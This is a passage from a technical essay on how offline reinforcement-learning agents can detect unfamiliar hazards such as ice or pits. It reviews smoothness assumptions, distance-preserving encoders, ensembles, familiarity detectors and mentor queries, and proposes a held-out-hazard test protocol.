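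Designers can exclude the pit world by assuming that rewards change smoothly. The robot's last forward move was 2 meters before the doorway and earned 0. If the reward for driving forward changes by at most 20 per meter, driving through the doorway can't earn less than −40, which rules out the pit. But the reward drops by 50 within a few centimeters at the edge of a pit, so assuming this limit means assuming that the building has no pits. With a limit that allows pits, the robot can't tell whether there is one behind the doorway. Smoothness assumptions are more useful for hazards that grow gradually, such as a floor that becomes steadily more slippery, if the designers know how fast conditions can change.

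Broader training data can fix an encoder that dropped a feature. Recordings from a refrigerated warehouse could lead it to represent ice, and recordings from several tasks could include rewards that depend on different objects. This assumes that whatever matters in the new place has also varied and mattered somewhere in the data. *Offline Action-Free Learning of Ex-BMDPs by Comparing Diverse Datasets* (2025) makes such an assumption explicit. Its method recovers the agent's controlled state by comparing datasets, and the proof requires those datasets to satisfy several coverage conditions. Large collections of images may make these conditions more plausible, but they don't guarantee that a particular hazard is among the images.

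Designers could also force the encoder to preserve distances between inputs:

$$\|\phi(s)-\phi(x)\| \ge c\,\rho(s,x)$$

where $\rho$ is a distance on the raw inputs and $c$ is positive. If this holds for all inputs, including new ones, the steep ramp can't land on the shallow one unless their raw images are identical. The constraint assumes that $\rho$ reflects what matters, which is the assumption behavioral distances were meant to avoid. In the earlier camera example, the wallpaper changed the image by 19 and the ice by 0.7. With $c = 0.1$, the constraint forces the embeddings at least 1.9 apart for the wallpaper, but only 0.07 apart for the ice. It also prevents the encoder from ever ignoring the wallpaper completely.

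Another option is to train several metrics and use the largest of their distances as a rough version of $\bar d$. This assumes that the networks' predictions differ where data are missing. If each of five networks had an independent 10% chance of predicting a pit, at least one would do so 41% of the time. But networks with the same design, trained on the same recordings, may all predict a delivery point behind the doorway because that is what they learned in the north corridor. If they share an encoder that has dropped the ice, the ice can't make their predictions differ.

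### A separate test of familiarity

A separate detector can check whether an input resembles the recorded ones without predicting rewards or transitions. *Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Projective Quasimetric Planning* (Kobanda, Radji and colleagues, 2025) combines such a detector with a learned temporal distance. Its agent plans routes through a maze using landmarks, which training pushes apart so that they cover the maze. When Kobanda and colleagues removed the detector, many landmarks drifted outside the reachable area. The learned distance then underestimated travel times through these "phantom" regions, so routes that didn't exist could look like shortcuts.

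The recordings contain no examples of unreachable places, so Kobanda and colleagues generated some from points between pairs of recorded states, such as a point inside the wall between two corridors, and from points beyond them. The full method, including the detector, reached 92% to 100% of its goals in ordinary mazes of three sizes, compared with 50% to 86% for quasimetric reinforcement learning. The landmarks and a different way of choosing actions may account for much of this improvement. In mazes with random teleporters, the method reached only 35% to 43% of its goals.

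The detector relies on the invented examples resembling the novel states the agent will meet. This is plausible for positions in a maze, but blending two photographs of dry floors produces a double exposure that doesn't look like ice. Kobanda and colleagues prove that their detector works if the recordings are dense throughout the reachable space and the invented points are dense in the region around it. Recordings from a warehouse with unexplored corridors don't meet the first condition, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the detector will flag those corridors, although it may.

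### New information from a mentor

The remedies so far fill gaps in the data with assumptions. A mentor can instead provide information about the new state itself. If the mentor knows what is behind the doorway, a robot that asks and is told "don't drive on" can infer that it is in the pit world rather than the goal world. But the robot won't ask if it wrongly treats the doorway as familiar.

Asking at random doesn't depend on the encoder. Trinh and colleagues suspect that it did well in CoinRun because the expert often stepped in early, before the agent had made a mistake. But as with the ice, the robot may run into the hazard several times before it happens to ask there. That may be acceptable if the robot only scratches a shelf, but not if it could fall into a pit.

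### Holding out a known hazard

Researchers can measure how often a distance fails in this way by leaving a known hazard out of the training data. For the warehouse, they would record trips on dry and icy floors, then delete every transition that starts or ends on ice and every image that shows ice. They would have to use only the remaining recordings to train the encoder, the distance and any separate detector, and to choose all the settings, since a deployed robot can't be tuned on hazards that nobody has recorded.

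The test needs ordinary trips, trips with harmless changes such as new wallpaper, and trips toward the ice. The researchers would set each method's threshold so that it raises an alarm on 5% of the ordinary and harmlessly changed trips, which stops a method from succeeding by flagging everything. They would count a hazard as missed if the robot approaches ice and gets no alarm while it still has room to stop. A detector that flags 5% of trips at random would miss 95% of the approaches to ice. If a method misses none of 59 independent approaches, the researchers can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 5% under the same conditions.

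They should also repeat the training with the icy recordings included:

| Trained without ice | Trained with ice | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Misses the ice | Detects the ice | The method needed data about this hazard |
| Misses the ice | Misses the ice | The distance ignores the hazard, the network learned it poorly, or the camera can't show it |
| Detects the ice | Detects the ice | The method generalizes to this hazard |

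When only the method trained without ice fails, the researchers can look for the cause by freezing its encoder and training a simple classifier to tell icy from dry floors using the embeddings. If even a flexible classifier can't do this, the encoder has probably lost the difference. If the classifier succeeds but the distances remain small, the method is more likely predicting rewards or transitions on ice incorrectly.

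*Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* introduces a similar test for image classifiers. The test holds out some of a dataset's classes, so the novel images can overlap heavily with the familiar ones. Existing detectors that learn without labels failed under the conditions given in the paper's theorem, and the usual benchmarks hadn't revealed this.

Testing one hazard isn't enough, because a distance might detect ice and miss an open stairwell. Researchers could hold out several hazards in turn and report the results for each, since an average can hide a hazard that the robot always misses. Good results would be evidence about similar hazards, but much weaker evidence about a hazard that nobody thought to include, because two buildings could give the same test results and differ only in that hazard.
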